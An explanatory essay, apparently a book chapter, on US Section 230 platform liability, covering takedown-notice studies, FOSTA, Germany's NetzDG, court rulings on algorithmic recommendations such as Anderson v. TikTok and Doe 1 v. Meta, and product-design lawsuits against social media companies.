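where *b* is what the website earns from the post, *p* is the chance of a legal claim and *L* is what the claim would cost. The value of the post to its author and readers does not appear in the formula. A newspaper faces legal threats too, but it has usually invested in the story and wants to publish it. A host with a billion posts hardly notices the loss of one.

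Section 230 makes liability for leaving material up very small for most claims, which removes the incentive to delete. Under notice and takedown, that liability is small until a complaint arrives and may then be very large. The copyright system in section 512 is therefore a good place to look for collateral censorship, and it also leaves written records. Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive to a public archive called Lumen.

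For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) and a team of law students examined by hand a random sample of 1,826 requests from the more than 108 million that reached the archive between May and October 2013. In 4.2 per cent, the targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. One request, for example, concerned a song by Usher but targeted a film about the House of Usher. If the sample was representative, about 4.5 million requests had this fault. Altogether, 28.4 per cent of the sample raised some substantive question. Some did not properly identify the work or the alleged copy, and about one in fourteen requests involved possible fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

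Almost all of these requests came from automated systems that search for infringing copies. But people send questionable requests too. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, which mostly came from individuals and small businesses, 70.2 per cent were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without them, the figure was still 36.8 per cent. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter found serious questions about the copyright claims in 31 per cent of notices from 2002 to 2005, before automation became common.

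These are percentages of requests, not of wrongful removals. A badly written request can still target a pirated film, and more than two thirds of the requests in the main sample concerned file-sharing or file-search sites. Google also usually removes only a search link, so the material itself stays online. On the other hand, in about a quarter of cases the material had already disappeared, and Urban and colleagues assumed that the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

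Google seems to have accepted most of the questionable requests. Urban and colleagues cite Google's reported overall removal rate of 97.5 per cent. If that rate applied to their main sample, Google refused at most about a tenth of the questionable requests.

Google received more than 99 per cent of the requests in the sample, so it provides little evidence about other companies. *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a blog post from Nova Southeastern University's copyright office, criticised news reports for applying the figure of almost 30 per cent to all piracy notices. The objection is fair, and Urban and colleagues had given the same warning. They also disclosed Google's funding and said that Google had no control over their methods or results.

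To learn about other services, they surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services received few notices and had employees review them, which worked reasonably well. A smaller group received too many to review by hand and processed them automatically. Services often removed material when in doubt because they did not want to "bet the company" on a dispute over a single item. That fear is rational because US copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work infringed wilfully, even if the owner proves no financial loss.

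Users rarely contested takedowns. Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in either sample, and the services they interviewed described the procedure as impractical. A user who sends a counter-notice asking for material to be restored risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner and still has to wait for the material to return. Congress added the procedure to protect lawful speech, and its failure suggests that similar safeguards could fail in other systems.

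Test notices offer more direct evidence, because the researcher knows the complaint is false. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, lists two such experiments from 2004 among the main studies of over-enforcement. Christian Ahlert and colleagues posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, with one British and one American internet provider, then complained that it infringed copyright. The British provider removed it. The American provider asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires. Sjoera Nas ran a larger test in the Netherlands with a text by Multatuli, a nineteenth-century Dutch author, and seven of ten providers took it down.

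Twelve attempts are too few to establish an error rate, and the experiments are more than twenty years old. Their results still fit the formula, since deleting an unimportant page took a provider less effort than finding out when an author had died. The American provider's response suggests that requiring a sworn statement can stop some false complaints.

It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to defamation. The potential damages for a single post are often smaller than in copyright, so a host might take more risks. But accusations are hard to check, which might make the host more cautious. Wilkinson probably predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but copyright notices can't show how large it is in defamation.

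### Less reason to prevent abuse

The formula for collateral censorship also leaves out the person a post harms. When *L* is close to zero, a website that cares only about money keeps any post that earns something, however much it harms the victim, and Section 230's critics object to this.

*The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017) opens with Omegle, a website that paired strangers for private conversations. Its front page promoted the site as a great way to meet new friends and warned, in the same paragraph, that predators had been known to use it. Citron and Wittes argued that Section 230, as judges had come to read it, protected even platforms designed to host illegal material. They proposed withdrawing the shield from those platforms and from others that deliberately host such material. They wrote that these "modest adjustments" would leave free expression and innovation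 intact.

Mary Anne Franks, another legal scholar, criticized the comparison with a Good Samaritan in the heading of Section 230. Good Samaritan laws protect a passer-by who tries to help a shooting victim, but not someone who watches the victim bleed to death or charges admission to see the body. Franks argued that judges had extended Section 230 to the online equivalents of people who watch or profit, and that this would "perversely encourage harmful acts".

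Eric Goldman and other defenders of Section 230 reply that the alternative would bring back the Prodigy problem, which Goldman calls the moderator's dilemma. A service would have to moderate either almost perfectly or hardly at all, whereas Section 230 lets it moderate imperfectly without being liable for every failure.

Citron argued that safety is unprofitable, because a platform that removes abusive material and users also loses viewers and their data. A response in Above the Law, a legal news site, points out that the largest platforms all have rules against such abuse. It argues that they enforce those rules badly because nobody can moderate so much material perfectly, not because Section 230 allows them to ignore abuse.

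The two sides are partly talking about different businesses. A large platform that sells advertising can lose money when abuse drives away users and advertisers, so it has some reason to moderate even without the threat of a lawsuit, while a website whose visitors come to see stolen intimate photographs has no such reason. Large platforms' moderation efforts are good evidence against the claim that immunity removes every incentive to prevent abuse. But they don't answer Citron and Wittes's complaint about websites built around abuse, or show whether large platforms would do more if victims could sue.

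### What happened after FOSTA

The effects of FOSTA, the 2018 act that let some trafficking victims sue platforms, are hard to isolate. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for commercial sex, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. Any change in the market from that month onward could be due to either event or both.

According to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, many platform operators moved their websites abroad, and buyers and sellers spread out across the remaining sites. Investigators then found it harder to gather tips and evidence because of the foreign websites, complex payment systems and the growing use of social media.

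Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new federal crime. GAO counted at least 11 federal cases against the operators of such platforms between 2014 and 2020, and only one included a charge under FOSTA's new provision. By March 2021 no court had awarded restitution or damages under it, and a judge had dismissed the only civil claim. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older laws, such as those against money laundering and racketeering, had worked well.

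Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director quoted in Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, thought it might be premature to dismiss FOSTA after three years. She noted that its most serious offence carries up to 25 years in prison, compared with 5 to 20 years for the older charges. GAO's count is also poor evidence about the effect of narrowing Section 230, because it covers only the new crime and the damages attached to it, not victims' suits under the older trafficking statute.

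Some websites reacted before anyone could sue or prosecute them. Craigslist closed its entire American personals section in March 2018, after Congress passed the bill but before the president signed it. Craigslist apparently decided the section was not worth the new legal risk. Most people who posted personal ads there had nothing to do with trafficking, which makes the closure a clear case of collateral censorship.

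Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* concludes from the available studies that FOSTA probably put sex workers at greater risk. They lost websites they had used to advertise and communicate, and some turned to more dangerous work on the street. Much of this evidence comes from surveys. In *Erased* (2020), for example, Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf reported that about a third of their online respondents had experienced more violence from clients, and nearly three quarters had less stable incomes. The respondents were not a random sample of sex workers, and the survey can't separate the effect of FOSTA from the effect of losing Backpage.

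The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp had a better comparison from an earlier period, because Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different American cities at different times during the 2000s. In a working paper, they compared cities that already had the section with cities that did not, and estimated that it reduced the homicide rate for women by 10 to 17 per cent. They suggested that the section let sex workers move indoors and screen clients more carefully.

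This estimate is large enough to raise doubt. It covers all women, but police records identify only a small share of female homicide victims as sex workers. For the estimate to be right, those records would have to miss a great many sex workers, or the advertisements would have to protect other women as well. The study also measures the effect of a website's arrival, not of a change in liability. It gives some reason to think that online advertising can make sex work safer, but it can't be used to estimate how many deaths FOSTA caused.

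### Germany's experiment with fines

Researchers have better data on Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018 and required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. They could compare Germany with its neighbours, and people who saw a lot of hateful material with people who saw little.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful after the law and that people used the moderated platforms more. In a 2023 draft, Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimated that the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees, a measure of how hostile the language is, fell by 4 per cent. Hateful content in tweets about migration also decreased in Germany because of the law, according to a comparison with Austria, where Twitter's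 own rules applied equally.

The law also seems to have reduced violence. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimated that hate crimes against refugees fell by 1 per cent for each additional standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. A standard deviation measures how much places typically differ from the average. Suppose one place had average exposure, another had one standard deviation more, and each would have had 200 attacks without the law. The law would then have prevented about two more attacks in the second place than in the first, which is a small effect. The method compares places with more and less exposure, so it does not directly give the total number of crimes that the law prevented across Germany.

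This is the best evidence that a legal duty to remove material can reduce harm offline. Ending Section 230's immunity might not have the same effect, because NetzDG worked differently from a private lawsuit. Regulators could fine a platform up to €50 million for systematic failures in handling complaints, but not for a single wrong decision. A platform therefore had less reason to delete every doubtful post than it would if each one could lead to a claim for damages.

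The effect on lawful speech is harder to judge. Average toxicity falls when a platform deletes illegal threats, but it also falls when the platform deletes harsh but legal political opinions, or when users choose their words more carefully. Researchers can't tell from toxicity scores which of these happened. To measure collateral censorship under NetzDG, they would need to see the deleted posts and decide which ones had broken German law.

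## Is a platform responsible for what its algorithm recommends?

Germany's law dealt with posts that a network had failed to remove, but many American lawsuits now concern posts that a platform's software picked out and showed to people who had not asked for them. In 1996, users mostly found material by opening a bulletin board or typing a search. Today a social network builds a different feed for each user, often ranking posts by how likely that user is to watch, read or respond. Section 230 covers this selection if it is part of publishing other people's material, but may not if it is the platform's own speech or conduct. Federal appeals courts disagree about which it is, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the question.

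### Required answers and open boxes

Section 230 doesn't protect a service for material it helped to develop, but Congress never defined "development". The most influential definition comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. To use the website, they had to choose from set answers about the sex, sexual orientation and family status of the roommate they wanted. Two fair-housing groups sued, arguing that the questions and answers broke federal and California housing discrimination laws.

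The judges considered each feature of the website separately. Roommates.com lost protection for the answers it required from everyone who used the website because, in a phrase that EFF quotes, it was "inducing third parties to express illegal preferences". It also lost protection for its search system, which used those answers to limit the results each person saw. But it kept protection for an open comment box, because if a user wrote there that he wanted only white tenants, the idea was his own and the website merely displayed it.

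Lawyers took two tests from the decision. Under the *material contribution* test, a website becomes a developer of unlawful material if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A website that supplies only *neutral tools*, which people can use for lawful or unlawful purposes, remains protected. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) described the test as new and warned website owners to take careful note of it.

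A website loses its protection only if it contributes to what makes the material unlawful, so helping to produce the material is not enough. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the judges in the Roommates.com case said that a dating website could require answers about sex, race and religion and let people search by them, because it is legal to choose a partner on those grounds. An ordinary search engine would also keep its protection, even if someone used it to look for discriminatory advertisements. The same software can therefore be protected on one website but not on another. Roommates.com won in the end because the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover a person's choice of roommate, but judges kept the tests for when a website is protected.

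These tests are harder to apply to a feed than to a form. Like the open comment box, a ranking algorithm doesn't make anyone write anything. But it determines who will read what people write, and a rule applied equally to every post can still favour the most hateful ones.

### Recommendation as a publisher's work

In the summer of 2019 two appeals courts ruled that recommending material is part of publishing it.

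*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* concerned Wesley Greer, who used a social website called Experience Project to ask where he could buy heroin. The website emailed him when another user replied. The heroin Greer bought from that user contained fentanyl, which killed him. His mother argued that the website had used machine learning to steer people towards drug-related groups and had then alerted Greer to the dealer's reply. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims. Judge Ryan Nelson recounted in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (9th Cir. 2026) that the *Dyroff* court regarded recommendations as "meant to facilitate the communication and content of others", and therefore as a publisher's conduct rather than the website's own message.

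In *Force v. Facebook*, American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped Hamas reach people likely to support it. The Second Circuit ruled for Facebook. The majority reasoned that newspapers and broadcasters had always arranged what they published. It saw no reason why a publisher should stop being one when it uses software to match material with a reader's interests, even if the reader never asked for that material.

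Chief Judge Katzmann, dissenting in part, would have limited the shield to a publisher's traditional activities, such as deciding whether to print, change or withdraw an item. He wrote that Facebook, by suggesting friends, groups and events, was also "proactively creating networks of people". Newspapers do not usually introduce their readers to one another. His dissent persuaded several later judges.

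The Supreme Court could have settled this question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to potential recruits. The Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 barred most of the family's claims.

The justices decided a related case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on the same day, though it did not involve Section 230. Relatives of a victim of an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law against aiding and abetting terrorism, which requires knowing and substantial assistance. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because the companies' algorithms had matched Islamic State's videos with users in the same way as any other videos, and merely failing to remove the group did not amount to taking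 part in the attack. The Gonzalez family's allegations were much the same, so the Court sent their case back without deciding whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

A platform can thus win a case about recommendations without using any legal shield, because the plaintiffs still have to prove a tort. This mattered again when the Buffalo case reached New York's highest court in 2026.

### From *Moody* to *Anderson*

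Plaintiffs gained a new argument from a dispute in which platforms stressed their editorial role. In 2021 Florida and Texas restricted large platforms' right to remove or demote users' posts, and the trade association NetChoice challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned the cases to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide which posts a feed contains and in what order. The First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, protects these choices in much the same way as a newspaper's.

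Kagan wrote that the Court was not considering feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Barrett doubted whether an algorithm that just gives people more of what they seem to like expresses anything.

Eight weeks later the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, applied *Moody* to Section 230. TikTok had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued TikTok, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* the appeals court revived it, by the following reasoning:

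1. Section 230 covers only information "provided by another", so a platform has no protection for its own speech.
2. Under *Moody*, a platform that compiles other people's posts in line with its own choices is engaging in expression of its own.
3. TikTok's algorithm chose videos for Nylah's "For You" page, the app's personal feed, from a variety of factors that included her demographics and past activity. The resulting selection was TikTok's own expression.
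4. Her mother was suing over that selection, so she was suing over TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 did not bar her claims.

The third step also explains why the court did not think Kagan's exception applied. TikTok did not simply react to what Nylah had clicked on.

The court's key step was to extend a conclusion about free-speech law to Section 230. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law site, quotes the court as saying that because curating is first-party speech under the First Amendment, "it follows that doing so amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too". Judge Matey, who wrote separately, relied instead on the common law's distinction between publishers and distributors, as Justice Thomas did in his criticism of *Zeran*.

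The appeals court did not find TikTok liable, and Nylah's mother would still have to prove that TikTok was at fault and caused the death. MLRC's *Third Circuit Cites First Amendment to Limit § 230 Protection* (2024) describes the ruling as covering "sua sponte" recommendations, meaning those the platform makes without a request. The judges observed that TikTok would have looked more like a repository of other people's videos if Nylah had found the challenge by searching for it. Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* reports that TikTok abandoned its appeal, so the Supreme Court did not review the ruling.

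### Whose speech is a recommendation?

A judge can accept everything in *Moody* and still reject the conclusion in *Anderson*. A First Amendment case depends on whether the government is interfering with somebody's expression, while a Section 230 case depends on who provided the information the plaintiff is suing over. For example, the editor of a poetry anthology expresses her taste by choosing the poems, and the government could not order her to add another, but the poets still wrote the poems.

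The wording of Section 230 supports this distinction. Congress barred judges from treating a service as a "publisher", and choosing what to print is a large part of a publisher's job. The statute's definitions also cover companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". If choosing posts made them the platform's own speech, the statute would protect a service like CompuServe and expose one like Prodigy to liability, which is the result Congress meant to reverse.

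Judge Berzon gave the best reply in her concurring opinion in *Doe 1*. She argued that every recommendation carries its own message, which only the platform provides. She considered a platform that recommends posts closer to a "direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter" than to a publisher. This is convincing as a description, because only TikTok suggested that Nylah watch the Blackout Challenge video, even though somebody else made it.

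Nylah's mother may still have been suing over the video as well as the suggestion, because her daughter's death may have required both. Nylah would not have been harmed if TikTok had recommended a cooking lesson in the same way. If TikTok had hosted the challenge without recommending it, she might not have seen it. Congress did not say who is responsible when a harm depends on both a user's material and a platform's choice.

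The material contribution test can separate such cases. If the false post accusing the contractor of fraud starts an argument among his neighbours, and an algorithm then shows it to 10,000 people instead of ten, the damage to his business grows, but the post was just as false and defamatory before. The platform added nothing to what made it unlawful and should keep its protection. In *Anderson*, the alleged wrong was showing a video of a dangerous stunt to a ten-year-old. Such a video may be lawful, and most adults can watch it safely, so any carelessness lay in the choice of viewer, which TikTok alone made. A judge could regard that choice as a material contribution without citing *Moody*.

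Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, also thought that the judges were right to allow claims about TikTok's own design but had used the wrong reasoning (McBrien 2024, *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*). Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, rejected both the reasoning and the result. He pointed out that the challenge is older than TikTok and the internet, and thought that the mother had sued the wrong party. The age of the challenge could matter if children were likely to hear about it anyway, but that is an argument about causation, which a jury can assess.

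The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, takes a position between the two sides. In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), its brief for the Buffalo case, it argued that Section 230 should protect recommendations unless the platform materially contributes to the illegality in a way that goes beyond "mere amplification". A platform would keep this protection for decisions inseparable from publishing, but not for other design or engineering decisions that cause harm. Under this rule, the contractor would lose. Nylah's mother might win, though TikTok would argue that it had only amplified a video.

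*Anderson* also faces a practical objection. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, an article in a George Mason University law review, warns of a new moderator's dilemma. A platform that demotes dangerous stunts because its rules discourage them is applying its own standards, so under *Moody* its feed is expression, and under *Anderson* it may lose its shield. A platform that ranks videos purely by what each user has watched before may fall within Kagan's exception and keep the shield. A cautious lawyer might then advise the first platform to stop demoting dangerous stunts. Ain's ruling against Prodigy created the same incentive in 1995.

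### Charleston and Buffalo

Two cases about racist mass shootings tested *Anderson* in other courts, and the judges in both rejected its approach or declined to use it.

In 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of the victims, argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Roof by showing him white supremacist material to hold his attention. The Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Zeran*, heard her case, *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child* (2025) reports that Judge Keenan dismissed it mainly because the claims objected to how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes" other people's posts. She compared the algorithm to newspaper editors who decide which stories to put on the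 front page.

Judge Rushing would have let part of the case continue. According to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*, she considered a recommendation to join a group or connect with another user to be "Facebook's own speech, for which it can be held liable". This is close to Katzmann's view in *Force*. The majority replied that the daughter had not alleged that Facebook recommended a specific hate group to Roof, or that such a recommendation led him to join one. A future plaintiff with better evidence about group suggestions might therefore still have an argument in the Fourth Circuit.

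In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the daughter's appeal (Insurance Journal, 2025), which does not mean the justices endorsed the ruling. Meta (2025) had pointed out in its brief that the Fourth Circuit also found her claims inadequate under South Carolina law, so she might have lost even if the justices had agreed with her about Section 230.

In the second shooting, in May 2022, a teenager killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and several other companies. They conceded that the companies could not be liable for merely publishing racist posts, but argued that the companies had designed defective products. The alleged defects included recommendation algorithms that had fed the killer a stream of racist and violent material, as well as features that had made him addicted.

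In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, voted three to two to dismiss the families' claims. Judge Lindley wrote that Section 230 has no exception for product liability and that the families' case depended on what the killer had read. He added that nobody could plausibly suggest the killer would have committed murder if he had become addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos".

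Lindley also rejected *Anderson*. He reasoned that if ranking turned users' posts into a platform's own speech, every platform with a ranked feed would be liable for every defamatory post in it. He saw no way to treat a platform as a publisher in defamation cases but not in product liability cases about the same facts. This is a strong objection to *Anderson*'s general rule, but it is weaker against a claim like the one Nylah's mother could have made without *Moody*. In that kind of claim, the alleged wrong is that the platform matched the video to the child, and a defamation case has no equivalent.

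He then argued that the companies would win even if *Anderson* were right. If the recommendations were other people's speech, Section 230 protected the companies, and if they were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment protected them under *Moody*. Lindley called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition.

The second half of this argument goes too far, because the First Amendment limits liability for a company's own speech but does not eliminate it. *Soldier of Fortune* was still held liable for an advertisement it had chosen to print. A judge who treats a recommendation as the platform's own speech would have to examine what kind of speech it was and how careless the platform had been. The families would probably have struggled at that stage, since they conceded that the racist posts themselves were constitutionally protected. A parent whose child had died copying a recommended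 stunt might have a stronger case.

The two dissenting judges thought that most of the claims were about features such as late-night notifications and weak parental controls, not users' posts. They added that a platform helps to develop information, within the meaning of Section 230, when its algorithm pushes different material to different people.

New York's highest court upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026, but largely for another reason. Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that four of seven judges found that the killer's actions were not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed their platforms. They did not decide whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms. They also upheld the dismissal of claims against Discord, Twitch, 4chan and Amazon, because the families had not identified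 the addictive features of those services.

Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the unsigned majority opinion is only six paragraphs long. Judge Halligan, who cast the fourth vote, explained that the killer had planned his attack in detail and that she knew of no court that had blamed a violent crime on provocative material. But she did not accept Lindley's view of the shield. New York's earlier case law protects a platform's "traditional editorial functions", and she wrote that this phrase does little to show whether a modern platform's conduct qualifies. The three dissenters would have let the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit go ahead.

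Lindley's opinion is therefore still the fullest discussion of algorithms by a New York appeals court, but the state's highest court has not adopted it. The families' lawyers were considering their options in late November. An appeal to the US Supreme Court looks unpromising, because the ruling for the largest platforms depended on New York's law of causation.

### A precedent that its judges dislike

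The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many of the largest platforms are based, so its rulings probably matter most to them. In April 2026 it dismissed *Doe 1*, a suit by two Rohingya women who sought at least $150 billion for members of their community. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority whom soldiers and civilians drove from their homes in Myanmar. The women argued that Facebook's ranking system had encouraged the violence.

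Judge Nelson explained their theory with an example. A user posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story attracts more angry comments and shares, so the algorithm shows it to more people, who also respond. The user sees which post got more attention and writes more like it. The plaintiffs called the likes, shares and comments "social rewards" and said that Facebook had helped to create the hatred in this way.

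The court applied the *Roommates.com* tests and found no material contribution. Facebook had given users a blank box and had not told them what to write. The court regarded Facebook's algorithm as neutral because it promoted whatever drew a response, without singling out posts about the Rohingya. The court also noted that the software in *Dyroff* was more personalised than Facebook's 2009 algorithm and still did not count as a contribution.

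Much therefore depends on what "neutral" means. The algorithm was neutral in that it applied the same rule to every post, but according to the plaintiffs, Meta had adjusted it to favour negative material because that kept people on Facebook longer. A uniform rule can still have effects that its designer expects and profits from. *Roommates.com* offers little help here, because the unlawful element in that case was plain from the questions on the form.

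All three judges in *Doe 1* said their court had stretched Section 230 too far, though precedent bound them. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, endorsed *Anderson* and urged the full court to reconsider. Nelson agreed that *Moody* had cast doubt on the precedent, but noted that neither his court nor the Supreme Court had explained how speech under the First Amendment relates to a platform's own content under Section 230. He thought the plaintiffs would probably lose under ordinary product liability law anyway.

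Nelson and Berzon disagreed about personalisation. Nelson thought an algorithm that learns each user's habits was further from traditional publishing than one that promotes whatever is popular, so he wanted to wait for a case about a modern personalised feed, or about a platform that boosts posts for its own editorial reasons. Berzon thought the degree of personalisation made no difference, because a recommendation is the platform's message even if an employee makes it by hand. Her position is simpler to apply, but unlike Nelson's, it would probably cover the "most popular" lists that newspapers had on their websites long before recommendation algorithms became a concern.

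The two women asked the full court to rehear the case. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reported in June that Meta opposed the request. On 3 November, three other Ninth Circuit judges decided *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), in which a trafficking victim argued that Instagram's targeted recommendations had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable people. They rejected that theory under *Dyroff*, which they said *Moody* had not overruled, but sent part of her case back to the trial court.

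### Which facts change the result

A federal appeals court's published rulings bind the federal trial courts in its region, but not other appeals courts. State courts can also interpret Section 230 independently, as New York's did. The same recommendation may therefore have different legal consequences depending on where the victim sues.

| Fact | Third Circuit | Ninth Circuit | Second and Fourth Circuits |
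|---|---|---|---|
| The platform recommends a post without a request | No shield if the selection is the platform's own expression (*Anderson*) | Shield applies (*Dyroff*, *Doe 1*) | Shield applies (*Force*, *M.P.*) |
| The algorithm is personalised | Helped to make the feed TikTok's own speech | No difference under current precedent | No difference in *Force* or *M.P.* |
| The user searched for the material | Undecided, but the shield is more likely to apply | Shield applies unless the website built the search around unlawful criteria (*Roommates.com*) | Shield very likely applies, since it covers even unrequested material |
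| The platform suggests a person or group | Undecided, though *Anderson*'s reasoning could extend to it | Shield applies (*Dyroff*, *Grindr*) | Shield applies in the Second Circuit; the Fourth has left some room for argument |
| An advertiser paid for the post | Undecided in *Anderson* | Shield applies to negligence claims (*Calise*) | Undecided in *Force* and *M.P.* |

Two of the Ninth Circuit cases in the table show how far its rule extends. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a dating app matched a minor with adult men who abused him. The app matched users by distance, and the boy argued that it should have prevented matches between adults and children. The judges held that Grindr could do so only by monitoring what users had submitted, which is a publisher's task. Berzon later wrote that she struggled to see what introducing people who are near each other has to do with publishing. The case is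 also a hard test for the material contribution approach because, as with Nylah and the video, the danger lay in a match that the company made.

In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), Facebook users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements alleged that Meta sought business from advertisers it knew were disreputable and helped them target vulnerable people. The judges still treated vetting advertisements as publishing and found that Meta had not contributed to what made the advertisements fraudulent. They allowed only the claims that Meta had broken its contractual promises to continue. Brazil, by contrast, presumes that platforms are liable for illegal paid advertisements. The justification is obvious, since a platform that takes money for a particular advertisement has an opportunity to check it and a direct interest in its success.

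American courts are split, so the contractor's chances depend on where he sues over the recommended post. In federal court in San Francisco he will lose under *Dyroff* and *Doe 1*, and a court in Richmond, Virginia, would reach the same result under *M.P.* In Philadelphia he can argue that the platform chose to show the accusation to his neighbours and that this choice was its own speech. The platform will reply that the accusation is still the user's, and it is unclear how *Anderson*'s reasoning applies to defamation. Even in Philadelphia, his chances are worse if a homeowner found the post by searching for his name.

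Even if the Philadelphia judge lets the claim proceed, the contractor still has to prove that the platform was negligent about the truth of the accusation, which is difficult if no employee read it and nobody had complained. He would have much better evidence of fault if he had emailed a certificate showing that he had no criminal record and the platform kept recommending the post, although the same email would make no difference in San Francisco.

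## What happened when plaintiffs sued over product design instead of content?

The Buffalo families argued that the platforms were defective products but lost, partly because the Appellate Division thought their case depended on what the killer had read. Other plaintiffs have had more success with design claims by suing over injuries that do not depend on any particular post. They blame a feature the company built, such as a camera filter or an endless feed. They argue that if the feature itself caused the harm, they are not treating the company as the publisher of a user's words, so Section 230 does not apply.

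### The speed filter

In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road and hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. Minutes earlier one of the passengers, Landen Brown, had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed over a picture. Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn one.

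The parents of two of the men sued the app's owner, Snap, for negligent design. They alleged that Snap knew or should have known what its users believed from news reports, a petition, another lawsuit and at least three earlier accidents. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings did not work.

A trial judge dismissed *Lemmon v. Snap* under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit revived it. Judge Wardlaw (2021) found that the duty Snap had allegedly broken came from its role as a product manufacturer, not as a publisher. Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted, for instance by disabling the filter at high speed. Snap had also created the filter and the rewards itself, so the claim did not rest on information from anyone else.

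Snap replied that the case depended on users' ability to send each other their speeds. Wardlaw accepted that publishing was loosely a cause of the accident, since Snap would have no business without it, but she did not think this made every claim against Snap a claim about publishing. She added that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the men other people's speeding pictures, even if those pictures had tempted them to drive faster. EFF therefore reads the ruling narrowly, as saying that a company may be liable for a defective tool but not for what other people make with it.

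Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, objected that the filter's only purpose is to create content. That is true, but the danger came from driving fast enough to take the picture, and would have been the same if Brown had never sent it. This makes *Lemmon* a fairly easy case. Cases about feeds are harder, because a feed consists almost entirely of other people's posts.

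### Endless scroll before a jury

Thousands of lawsuits now make design claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap on behalf of children who could not stop using their services. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, brought the first to reach a jury. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial in Los Angeles. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the bottom of the feed, and autoplay, which starts the next video unless the user stops it.

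The jury instructions were meant to keep the case outside Section 230. Calvert (2026) reports in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* that jurors could not hold the companies liable for allowing other people's content to appear or for recommending it to K.G.M. They could find liability only if negligence in the platforms' design or operation was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The jury therefore could not rely on the kind of recommendation claim that has divided the appeals courts.

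On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation for injuries that included anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with one's appearance. It awarded another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta's share of the $6 million total was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

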